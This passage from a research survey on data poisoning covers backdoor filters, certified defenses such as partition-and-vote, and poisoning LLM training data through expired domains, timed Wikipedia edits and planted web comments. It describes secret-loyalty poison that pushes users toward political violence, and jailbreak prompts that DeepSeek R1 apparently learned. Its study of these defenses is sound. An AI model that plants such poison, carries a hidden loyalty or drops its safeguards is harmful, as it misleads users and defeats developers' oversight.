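They then propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They call a feature strong if adding one more training example that has it greatly changes how the model handles other examples that have it. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defense to flag the planted trigger first.

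To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small models, each on a random part of a poisoned CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each picture affected a model's answers on every other picture. Pictures with the same trigger support one another, so the researchers searched for groups with unusually strong mutual support. They then removed the 10% of pictures that appeared most often in such groups, or 20% in one case with more poison.

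The filter worked in all eight tests. In one, 1.5% of the pictures had a trigger and a false label, and the trained model classified only 19.9% of pictures with the trigger correctly. After the removal, it classified 85.1% correctly, about the same as for pictures without the trigger. The filter also lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the tests. When 1.5% of the data is poisoned and the filter removes 10%, at least 85% of what it removes must be clean.

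An existing defense based on the third assumption in the table did slightly better than the new method in six of the eight tests. In one of the other two, it left accuracy on triggered pictures at 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the new method. Training 100,000 models is feasible with tiny pictures but not for a large language model.

### Filters for poisoned pictures

A defense can do worse than chance when its assumption fails. Zeng and colleagues used five automatic methods to pick the pictures in each class that were most likely to be clean. Against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, all 100 pictures that one method picked from the attacked class were poisoned. A random choice would have included about ten poisoned pictures. The method probably failed because it picked pictures that a model rated as typical of the class, and Narcissus alters pictures to make them look more like their class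 to a model.

Many defenses start from a small set of examples that the developer trusts, so that they don't have to guess what clean data looks like. These defenses can be extremely sensitive to mistakes in that set. One detector caught 99.95% of the poison when it had 100 clean pictures, but only 3.11% after Zeng and colleagues replaced one of them with a poisoned picture. Since inspectors miss most subtle poison, a developer can't easily rule out such a mistake. Zeng and colleagues developed a method for choosing the trusted set that picked only clean pictures under a wide range of attacks.

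*SAGE* describes a filter that uses known examples of both clean and poisoned data. For CIFAR-10, it needs only 22 verified pictures, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. It compares every other picture with these and removes those that resemble the poisoned ones more than the clean ones. *SAGE* tests the filter on three attacks that cause an error on one chosen picture, including feature collision and gradient matching, with pixel bounds of 8, 16 and 22. On average, the filter found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

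Between 35% and 51% of the pictures the filter removed were clean, which corresponds to a false positive rate of only about 0.5% to 1%. When 1% of the data is poisoned, even a good filter can be wrong about half the pictures it flags. The filter discarded no more than 2% of the collection, less than some other filters do. EPIC, which drops examples that look isolated during training, removed about 40% of the pictures in the gradient-matching tests and found fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned ones. It still cut the attack's success rate to between 5% and 10%, but the developer lost nearly 20,000 clean pictures.

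*SAGE* was less effective in other tests. On a larger collection with 200 classes, it found only about half of the poison, but this still cut the attack's success from 30% to 10%. Against one clean-label backdoor, the trigger still worked 46% of the time after filtering. The method also requires someone to find two poisoned pictures first. If 1% of the pictures are subtly poisoned and inspectors catch 14% of them, they would have to look at about 1,400 pictures to find two, and would wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. The researchers therefore assume a forensic expert who examines each picture much more carefully.

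### Language models that read the data

A language model can read every answer in a large post-training set, which few developers could ask people to do. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on overt poison in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. The poisoned conversations taught a model to encourage users toward extreme acts, such as political violence, when those acts would help a particular politician. Lamerton and Roger mixed them with ordinary conversations in three proportions, sampled 100 at random from each mix, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. The table shows how many received the highest rating.

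| Poisoned share of the mix | Rated 5 | Truly poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The share of correct flags falls from 71% to 60% and then to 33%, but the monitor doesn't seem to get worse. Random samples of 100 conversations should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so the monitor caught somewhere between a third and a half each time. It also flagged two clean conversations each time, a false positive rate of about 2%. Its flags became less reliable because there was less poison to find. The counts are very small, but if the rates held for a set with 0.1% poison, only about one flag in 50 would be correct.

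Lamerton and Roger argue that even at the lowest proportion, a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. This is reasonable for a sample of 100, since three conversations are easy to read. But a clean set would probably also produce about two flags per hundred, so a flag alone isn't evidence of an attack. At that rate, someone would have to read about 20,000 conversations flagged by the monitor in a set of a million.

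Subtler poison was much harder to filter in the *Insider Training* experiments, which assumed an attacker inside the company. The attacker wanted a model to favor either turkeys (the bird) or the United Kingdom. In one attack, the attacker covertly poisoned every training answer, and none of the answers mentioned the favored subject. In the other, the attacker slipped in prompts that encouraged the model to talk about the subject, and a compromised grading system rewarded the model for praising it.

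The developer had three filters. One used a language model to find suspicious themes and then check each example against them. The word filter looked for unusually frequent words, and the meaning filter looked for examples that resembled one another more than they resembled clean data. For comparison, the researchers also removed a random 10% of the examples. In the table, the first figure is the share of poison that each filter caught and the second is the false positive rate. The covert sets contained no clean examples, so they have no false positive rate.

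| Filter | Covert answers, turkeys | Covert answers, UK | Planted prompts, turkeys (25% poison) | Planted prompts, UK (25% poison) | Existing prompts about the UK (50% poison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
| Language model | 4% | 10% | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Meaning | 16% | 7% | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

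The meaning filter caught 68% of the planted prompts about turkeys, the only result that would be of much use to a developer. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of ordinary Alpaca examples, so a batch of prompts about them stands out. The United Kingdom appears in 2.2%, and the same filter caught only 6% of the planted prompts about it. Two of the filters caught less of the covert turkey poison than random removal did. These filters look for examples that stand out, and no example does when every answer is poisoned in the same way.

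Filtering didn't noticeably weaken the covert attacks. The planted prompts became less effective, but for the United Kingdom random removal reduced their effect about as much as the real filters did, so the improvement may have been due to chance. These attacks also needed at least 25% of the prompts or 75% of the answers to be poisoned, an amount only an insider could easily supply.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al.) also found that covert poison survived all 11 data-level defenses tested. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., Anthropic, October 2026) reported that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Filters are still useful against overt poison, such as the calls to violence, and blocking it may limit the worst an attacker can do.

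### Looking for the damage after training

If poison gets past the filters, the developer can still examine the trained model. Lamerton and Roger tried this on their disloyal models with five kinds of test, from asking directly about hidden loyalties to having the model continue a conversation by itself. The testers never exposed the loyalty when they didn't know which politician was involved, and even when they did, the best result was 17%, for direct questions to one of the models. Reading a sample of the training data worked far better, at least for poison this blatant.

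Those tests used only the models' answers. A model's internal activations can reveal more. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models trained on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. The models began to misbehave more generally only when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was incorrect. But an internal feature connected with that misbehavior became active at just 5%, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The feature works a little like a test on the whole data set, because it responds to the combined effect of many examples. However, a developer has to know which feature to watch, and a secret loyalty might not activate the same one.

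## Guarantees against limited and arbitrary changes

A developer who can't find the poisoned data may still be able to limit the damage. Some defenses come with a certificate, a proof that no attacker within a stated capability level can change a given result, such as the label a model gives one photograph. The proof also covers attacks within that level that nobody has invented yet.

### A filter determines what the attacker can use

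An attacker may submit any example, but only those that pass the filter reach the model, so the filter turns arbitrary changes into limited ones. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calls these examples the feasible set, F. An attacker who knows the filter's rule can use any example in F, even one that doesn't resemble any original.

The attacker in this work adds examples to a clean set of n. Let s be the number of added examples divided by n. For any choice of weights θ, define

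U(θ) = (1/n) · Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + s · max L(x, y; θ)

The sum is over the clean examples, and the maximum is over every example in F. U is the average loss on the clean data plus the poisoned share times the largest loss that any permitted example could cause.

The trained model's average loss on the clean data can't exceed U(θ), whichever poisoned examples the attacker chooses. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so the trained model's total is no higher than the total for θ. That total, divided by n, is at most U(θ), because no poisoned example can have a higher loss under θ than the worst one in F. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone is no higher than its total.

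The developer can therefore search for the θ that makes U smallest. If some θ has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 anywhere in F, then poison equal to 30% of the clean data can't raise the clean loss above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Without a filter, the attacker could use examples with an enormous loss, and the bound would be too large to be useful.

The argument requires training to find the lowest possible total loss. Training does this for the linear classifiers in the paper, but an attacker might steer a neural network into a poor solution. The bound applies to new data only if the training set is large enough to be representative and the filter removes few important clean examples. Computing the bound requires a clean data set, which a developer under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defenses at the design stage.

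They first tested filters that knew the true average of each class and removed examples too far from it. On 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% and 10%, respectively. On IMDB reviews, which were much more vulnerable, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. These reviews contain 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives the attacker many options inside F.

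A real filter has to estimate the averages from data that may already contain poison. Against such a filter, 30% poison raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, because the poison shifted the averages and moved the boundary of F. With 5% or less, the researchers could still certify that the damage was small. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later presented stronger attacks that get past several common filters. With 3% poison, they raised the error on IMDB to 29% and on a set of spam emails from 3% to 24%.

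### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) developed a defense against arbitrary changes that needs no filter. They split the training data into k parts, assigning each example to a part based only on its own content. For images, they add up the pixel values and divide by k, and the remainder is the part number. With 50 parts, an image whose pixel values add up to 300,007 goes into part 7.

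They then train a separate model on each part, fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples so that the same part always produces the same model. To classify a new picture, they run every model on it and choose the label with the most votes.

An attacker who adds one example changes only the part it falls into. Every other part still holds the same examples and produces the same model, which casts the same vote. The poison may completely ruin the model trained on the affected part, but that model has only one vote. The same reasoning applies to removing an example, and it makes no difference what the example contains. The guarantee depends on the splitting rule. If the developer assigned examples to the parts in rotation, one extra example could move all the later ones into different parts and change every vote.

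Suppose 210 models vote on a photograph, 150 for "stop sign" and 60 for "speed limit". One change can at most take a vote from "stop sign" and give it to "speed limit", which narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 44 changes the count is at worst 106 to 104, and after 45 it is 105 to 105. The result therefore tolerates 45 changes if ties go to "stop sign" and 44 if they go to "speed limit". In general,

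tolerated changes = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and its closest rival, t is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the new version may fall into a different part. The stop sign's label is therefore safe against 22 replacements.

With k models, the guarantee cannot exceed k/2 changes. Splitting the training data into more parts raises this limit but leaves each model with less data. The table shows the median guarantee, which is the largest number of added or removed examples for which the vote is still provably correct on half of the test pictures.

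| Data set | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs (39,209 photographs) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so simple that the vote works well even when each model is trained on about 20 of them and is right only half the time by itself. Photographs are much harder to classify, and the best guarantee for CIFAR-10 covers only four replaced pictures, while gradient matching altered 500. The vote might well withstand that attack too, but there is no proof that it does.

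Partition-and-vote may be hard to improve on by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poison that any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that its models need as little data as possible to learn.

Researchers differ on whether the method's guarantee covers backdoors. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) say that partitioning can't be used to reason about them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) counts them as covered, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without poisoned data. The vote guarantee holds for a picture containing a trigger, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't count the votes on such a picture, and so can't tell how large the guarantee is.

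### Following the weights through training

The 2024 method of Sosnin and colleagues analyzes the training of a single model. For each weight, it records the lowest and highest values that the weight could have under any permitted attack. Both start at the weight's initial value. At each training step, the method works out the lowest and highest possible average gradients, Δ_low and Δ_high, and updates the range:

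θ_low ← θ_low − α · Δ_high

θ_high ← θ_high − α · Δ_low

After training, a prediction is certified if every combination of weights within the ranges gives the same label.

For limited changes, the method calculates how far an alteration within the bounds could push each example's gradient, then assumes that the attacker alters the n worst examples in the batch. For arbitrary changes, this calculation has no finite answer, because one bizarre example could have an enormous gradient. The developer therefore has to clip the gradients, cutting off any value beyond a cap κ. The method then assumes that the attacker removes n examples and substitutes others whose gradients are at the cap:

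Δ_high = (1/b) · (sum of the b − n highest gradients + nκ)

Here b is the batch size, and the calculation runs separately for each weight.

With a batch of 100, one poisoned example, a cap of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the attacker can move a weight by at most 0.002 in either direction in the first step. If these shifts added up, they would reach 2 after 1,000 steps, which could easily make the range too wide to prove anything. In practice the range can grow faster, because uncertainty about the weights makes later gradients uncertain. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The budget n applies to each batch, so the attacker may poison n examples in every batch.

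In one experiment, the researchers took a small image network that could tell healthy retinal scans from diseased ones and retrained its final layers on a further condition. Each batch of 6,000 scans included 3,000 that might be poisoned. When the attacker could change only labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 scans per batch were mislabeled. When the attacker could change only pixels, by up to 0.02, it stayed above that level until about 500 scans per batch were altered. The guarantees were weaker when the attacker could change both pictures and labels arbitrarily.

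The researchers also applied the method to a network with 50 hidden units that predicts household electricity use, and to the final layers of a network that steers a car. On MNIST with flipped labels, the method never gave a better guarantee than partition-and-vote, but it needed only one model instead of 3,000. Across the four data sets, a training step took 1.3 to 10 times as long as usual.

### Finding the exact worst case

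These ranges overstate the danger because they combine the worst case for every weight, which no single poisoned data set could produce. The 2026 paper by Sosnin and colleagues avoids this problem by expressing the changes to the data, every training step and the final test as one large optimization problem. A solver then searches for the most damaging attack, tracking the best one found so far and a proven upper bound on the damage from any attack. When the damage from the best attack equals the bound, the worst case is known exactly. If the solver runs out of time first, the bound is still a valid certificate.

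A yes-or-no variable for each training example marks whether the attacker changes it, and the new values must be ones the chosen capability level allows. Arbitrary changes allow such a wide range of values that the upper bound becomes loose. For these changes, the researchers represent the attacker's n examples separately and keep the tighter calculations for the original examples.

All the models in the experiments had a single linear layer, and the solver had an hour for each problem. The data sets were tiny:

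- **Iris:** 80 flowers for training, with up to eight arbitrary replacements.
- **Diabetes:** 320 patients, where the attacker could shift 50 of the numerical labels by up to 0.5. The worst attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.
- **Halfmoons:** 100 artificial points with flipped labels. The solver found the exact worst case only for five flips or fewer.

There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six, so the search quickly becomes unmanageable. The exact method is still an advance on problems of this size, because earlier methods that rely on ranges, including the one from 2024, gave a certified accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments.

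### How large a guarantee each level allows

Levine and Feizi also built a version of partition-and-vote for an attacker who can flip labels but can't change the pictures. All the models can therefore share features learned from all the pictures without their labels. Each model needs only the labels in its own part to learn which features go with which class. The split doesn't depend on labels, so a flipped example stays in the same part and counts as one change.

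The table compares the best median guarantees. The column for replaced examples is half the one for added or removed examples, rounded down.

| Data set | Added or removed examples | Replaced examples | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 509 | 254 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 4 | 392 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 10 | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers almost 100 times as many flipped labels as replaced pictures. Most of this gain comes from trusting the pictures, which lets all the models share features learned from them. With 1,000 parts, each model has only about 50 labels, yet the vote reaches 89% accuracy with shared features, compared with 45% without them. However, the guarantee lapses if the attacker alters even one picture, because every model depends on the shared features. On MNIST the gain is much smaller, since a model can learn digits from very few examples without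 shared features.

Limiting the attacker to small pixel changes helps far less than limiting it to label flips. Levine and Feizi describe a method by Weber and colleagues that certifies models against small pixel changes with the labels left intact. On the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s, its largest guarantee covered a total distortion of two pixels across the entire training set. With a specialized defense against label flipping, Levine and Feizi guaranteed 95.5% accuracy on the same task after 5,952 flips. Partition-and-vote can't provide a guarantee against an attacker who slightly alters every image, because the changes reach every part of the training set.

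The usual vote count is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a single flipped label can change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flips each model can withstand, then finds the fewest flips that would change enough votes to alter the outcome. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the original winner. The attacker has to change four models' votes, so the usual guarantee is three flips. If changing each model's vote takes at least 50 flips, the guarantee is 199.

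This changes how many parts the developer should use. For one type of model on CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 219 label flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These medians are all below the best that Levine and Feizi reported with other models, but they show that a developer may not need thousands of models. With a single model trained on all the data, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify some CIFAR-10 pictures against as many as 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. The calculations assume infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate, and they cover only label flipping.

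### Why large language models remain out of reach

Partition-and-vote is the most practical of these methods against arbitrary changes, but it would be extremely wasteful in pretraining. To tolerate 250 added documents, the number that implanted the gibberish backdoor, a developer would need at least 500 models, even if all of them agreed before the documents were added. The largest model in that experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. Split among 500 models, that leaves 520 million tokens each, enough for only 26 million weights at 20 tokens per weight. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to produce each token of an answer.

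The other methods have different obstacles. The feasible-set bound doesn't hold for neural networks. The ranges in the 2024 method widen with every step and tend to become much looser in deep networks. They are also especially loose when a model chooses among many classes, as a language model does with tens of thousands of tokens. The exact method struggles even with a linear model and 100 data points.

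In 2026, Ghitu and Wicker extended partition-and-vote to the later training of small language models. In text, unlike in pictures, changing one token can change everything after it, so their models vote on each token before moving on to the next. They also distinguish between stability, where the attacker can't change the answer, and validity, where the attacker can't produce a particular harmful answer.

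Validity is often easier to guarantee. Suppose 14 of 20 models vote to begin an answer with "Sorry", five with "I" and one with "Sure". An attacker can make "I" win with five changes but needs seven to make "Sure" win.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts, trained a copy of a one-billion-weight model on each, and had the models vote on each tool call. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the result to a different valid tool call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

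Guarantees for free-form answers were much weaker. The researchers split a set of human preference data into 20 parts and trained models with one to four billion weights. With one poisoned example, plain voting guaranteed about the first six tokens of an answer on average. With nine, it guaranteed half a token or less. In practice, the vote did better than it guaranteed. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote.

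These guarantees cover only the data that the developer splits. All 500 tool-using models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could carry over to all of them, and they could then all vote for the attacker's answer.

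## What outsiders can place in web training data

None of these guarantees covers the pretraining of a large language model, so the risk there depends heavily on what outsiders can get into the data. Anyone can publish a web page, though that may not let them put whatever they want into a training set. Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer* that an attacker may not have to break into any system, because it may be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems will probably collect it.

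After an outsider publishes a page, its text reaches the training data only if a crawler visits the page, a program selects the text to keep, and the page passes the developer's filters.

### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could actually change the training data, an ability that hundreds of earlier papers had assumed.

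"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten image collections distributed as lists of web addresses, usually with captions. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list controls what later users download from it. Expired domains accounted for between 0.29% and 6.48% of the pictures in each collection, with the highest shares in the oldest ones. In every collection, control of 0.01% of the pictures cost less than $60 a year. Even on the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it, or about 750,000 pictures, for less than $1,000.

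This attacker can make arbitrary changes to the pictures but can't change the captions, which are part of the published list. To test whether that was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model give a chosen photograph the wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

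The researchers bought six domains from each collection but didn't poison any public data. They answered every request with a "not found" message and counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier poisoning. More than 175 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed since its release, but none of the changes they examined looked malicious. In a smaller collection, one domain fitted the pattern of an attack, but its new owner was using it to show advertisements.

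Developers train on copies of Wikipedia that are released at regular intervals. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy even if an editor undoes it just afterwards. Using past editing records, and without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were more exposed than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep attackers from reaching these totals, but an attacker interested in one subject might need only a few articles.

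After a warning from the researchers, the maintainers of six of the collections added a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file changes. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to discard pictures whose hashes don't match.

The hash check stops this attack, but it also rejects pictures that somebody has merely resized or compressed again. Of the 2.9 million pictures still online from one 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 62%, probably almost all of them harmless. That may be why three large collections released after the warning had no hashes.

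For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back until editors had time to correct it. Editors would catch 90% of bad edits with a delay of one day, compared with 50% with a delay of five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

### From a comment to a training document

Wikipedia now supplies very little of the text that language models learn from. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the openly published training data for the Olmo models, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* therefore examines comment sections, which let visitors to all kinds of websites add text to pages they don't own.

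The study's method, called HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that text aimed at a randomly chosen web page ends up in the finished training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page can take the text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step. To estimate the first, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. For the other two, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the kind of software that produced Dolma 3. No live website was affected. The last column of the table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

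| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules about length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

An attacker who tries a random web page has about a 0.13% chance overall of getting a poisoned document into the training set. To get in 250, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, most of which would have nowhere to post. But an attacker who reached every page with comments would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes.

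Nobody has shown that 250 comments can implant anything in a model, and the comparison with the gibberish backdoor favors the attacker too much. That backdoor's 250 documents were long and mostly poison, while 250 comments would contain only about 9,400 words in total, surrounded by whatever else was on each page.

The 0.13% could also be too high. It counts every page with comments, but according to the study's survey of comment platforms, only about 23% of such pages accept posts from people without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the figure to about 0.03%. Spam protection and moderators would reduce it further, and neither is visible in a saved page. The study tested only one set of filters, so other developers' crawlers and filters may give quite different results.

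### Filters that inspect by accident

Developers built these steps to save computing power and improve their models, without attackers in mind, but the steps still act as a kind of inspection.

Most of a stored web page is code, menus and other clutter, so the first step is to extract the readable text. The extraction program dropped 28% of the planted comments, presumably because it classified them as clutter. The researchers also checked more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most advertisements appear only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them. Even when the researchers ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, they found no advertiser's words in the page text. Buying advertising space therefore doesn't work for this kind of poisoning, although it lets strangers put content on other people's websites,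 as comment sections do.

Duplicate removal made no difference in the study, even when the same comment was posted on many pages, because the filter compared whole documents. Two different articles with the same comment still counted as different documents. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for 34 European languages, reports a finer method that also removes paragraphs with heavy overlap. This might catch a comment that appears on many pages.

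The remaining filters apply to the whole page. Simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, along with pages from blocked addresses. The language filter discards pages that don't appear to be in English, whether or not they are poisoned. A small classifier then scores each page for quality, and the page must reach a threshold that depends on its topic.

Together, these three filters passed 5.5% of the pages with planted comments, but only 7.2% of the same kind of page with its genuine comments, so they were hardly detecting the poison. If 1% of pages with comments are poisoned before filtering, almost 0.8% of those that remain are poisoned. The filters therefore help little against an attack that depends on the poisoned share of the data. They do more to hinder an attack that depends on the number of poisoned documents, because the attacker has to plant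 comments on about 18 times as many pages, but an attacker who can automate the work may be able to do that.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters. The rewritten comments weren't significantly more likely to pass. Whether a comment passes probably depends mostly on the page around it, which the attacker doesn't control. The comment's truth doesn't seem to matter much, since one claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter.

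Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages in clearer prose and train on the result. When the researchers tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents. A trigger phrase attached to harmful questions and answers survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content survived in 70%. Plain claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rephrasing would probably destroy the gibberish backdoor but leave most ordinary falsehoods in place.

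Web data that no person reviews is still filtered, so an outsider's real capability level lies somewhere between limited and arbitrary changes. The outsider doesn't have to fool a human reader, but their text has to look like ordinary writing on an acceptable page. The filters restrict the form of the text much more than its meaning.

### What planted comments do to a model

Placing text in the training set doesn't guarantee that it will affect the model. In the study, researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with short exchanges that favored one company or product over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of statements that were identical except that the two names were swapped, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version.

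For the largest model, this happened 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% of the time when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, and 71.5% of the time when 0.1% were. Even the smaller amount of poison is roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the filter test.

Post-training on clean sample answers removed most of the effect. The largest model's preference ended up only two or three percentage points above an unpoisoned model's, whatever the dose. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the agent experiment, however, the backdoor tied to a file path grew stronger during post-training, perhaps because clean examples rarely contain the trigger. The models were small by current standards, and the downward trend may not continue in larger ones.

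The study suggests that two groups of developers are likely to be most exposed. The first works in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the data. The Wikipedia estimates support this, since most of the smaller editions were easier to poison than the English one, and models for those languages rely on Wikipedia more. The second group publishes its data sources and filters, so an attacker can study both. The evidence for this second risk is weaker, because tailoring comments to public filters gained little.

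To reduce the risk, the researchers suggest that developers filter comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page over time to find text that visitors have added.

### Attempts so far

Accounts of real poisoning attempts often confuse training with search. Many chatbots look up web pages while answering a question, so a planted page can change an answer within hours without any training. The developer can stop this by blocking the site, but blocking it doesn't undo the influence of text the model has already learned in training, because that influence is in the weights.

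Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonym of a well-known breaker of chatbot safeguards, had published a large collection of prompts for getting around such safeguards in public code repositories. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 dropped its safeguards when a user referred to this work, even without an internet connection. They conclude that the model had learned the prompts in training. They may well be right, but they inferred this from the model's behavior and did not examine the training data.

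In the other case, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max retrieved the planted text through its search tool. A researcher at the security company Cato Networks told The Stack, a technology news site, that he would class this as indirect prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads while in use. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same repositories.

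Some people want to damage AI models in general. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, supplies website owners with faulty program code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The technology news site Futurism reported that, according to a member, the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. The site found it unclear how many websites would take part or whether developers could easily filter the code out. Such general harm depends on the poisoned share of the data, so the project would probably need very wide participation.

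A Reddit group with 46,000 followers has similar aims. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo. This affected search results, but it doesn't show that any model learned the claim.

The largest known campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, so researchers suspect the real audience is AI systems. Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news outlet, reported that the watchdog group NewsGuard found leading chatbots repeating the network's narratives in 33% of their answers. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that in a test by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots named the network as a source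 for only two of 30 questions, although it had published more than 800,000 articles in German. The two tests measured different things, because a chatbot can repeat a claim without citing the site it came from. Neither test can show that a model learned the claims in training rather than retrieving them when asked, and NewsGuard itself referred to the chatbots' "retrieved data".

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for articles from the Pravda network in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny number beside the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release. To test whether a model had learned a text, DFRLab gave the opening sentence to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and checked whether it could continue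 the text word for word. The test couldn't work for most Pravda articles because they appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

For older material, the results were uneven:

- **RT:** The model reproduced an article by this Russian state broadcaster almost exactly. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.
- **Doppelgänger:** The model reproduced nothing from a website belonging to this Russian influence operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 copies of its pages.
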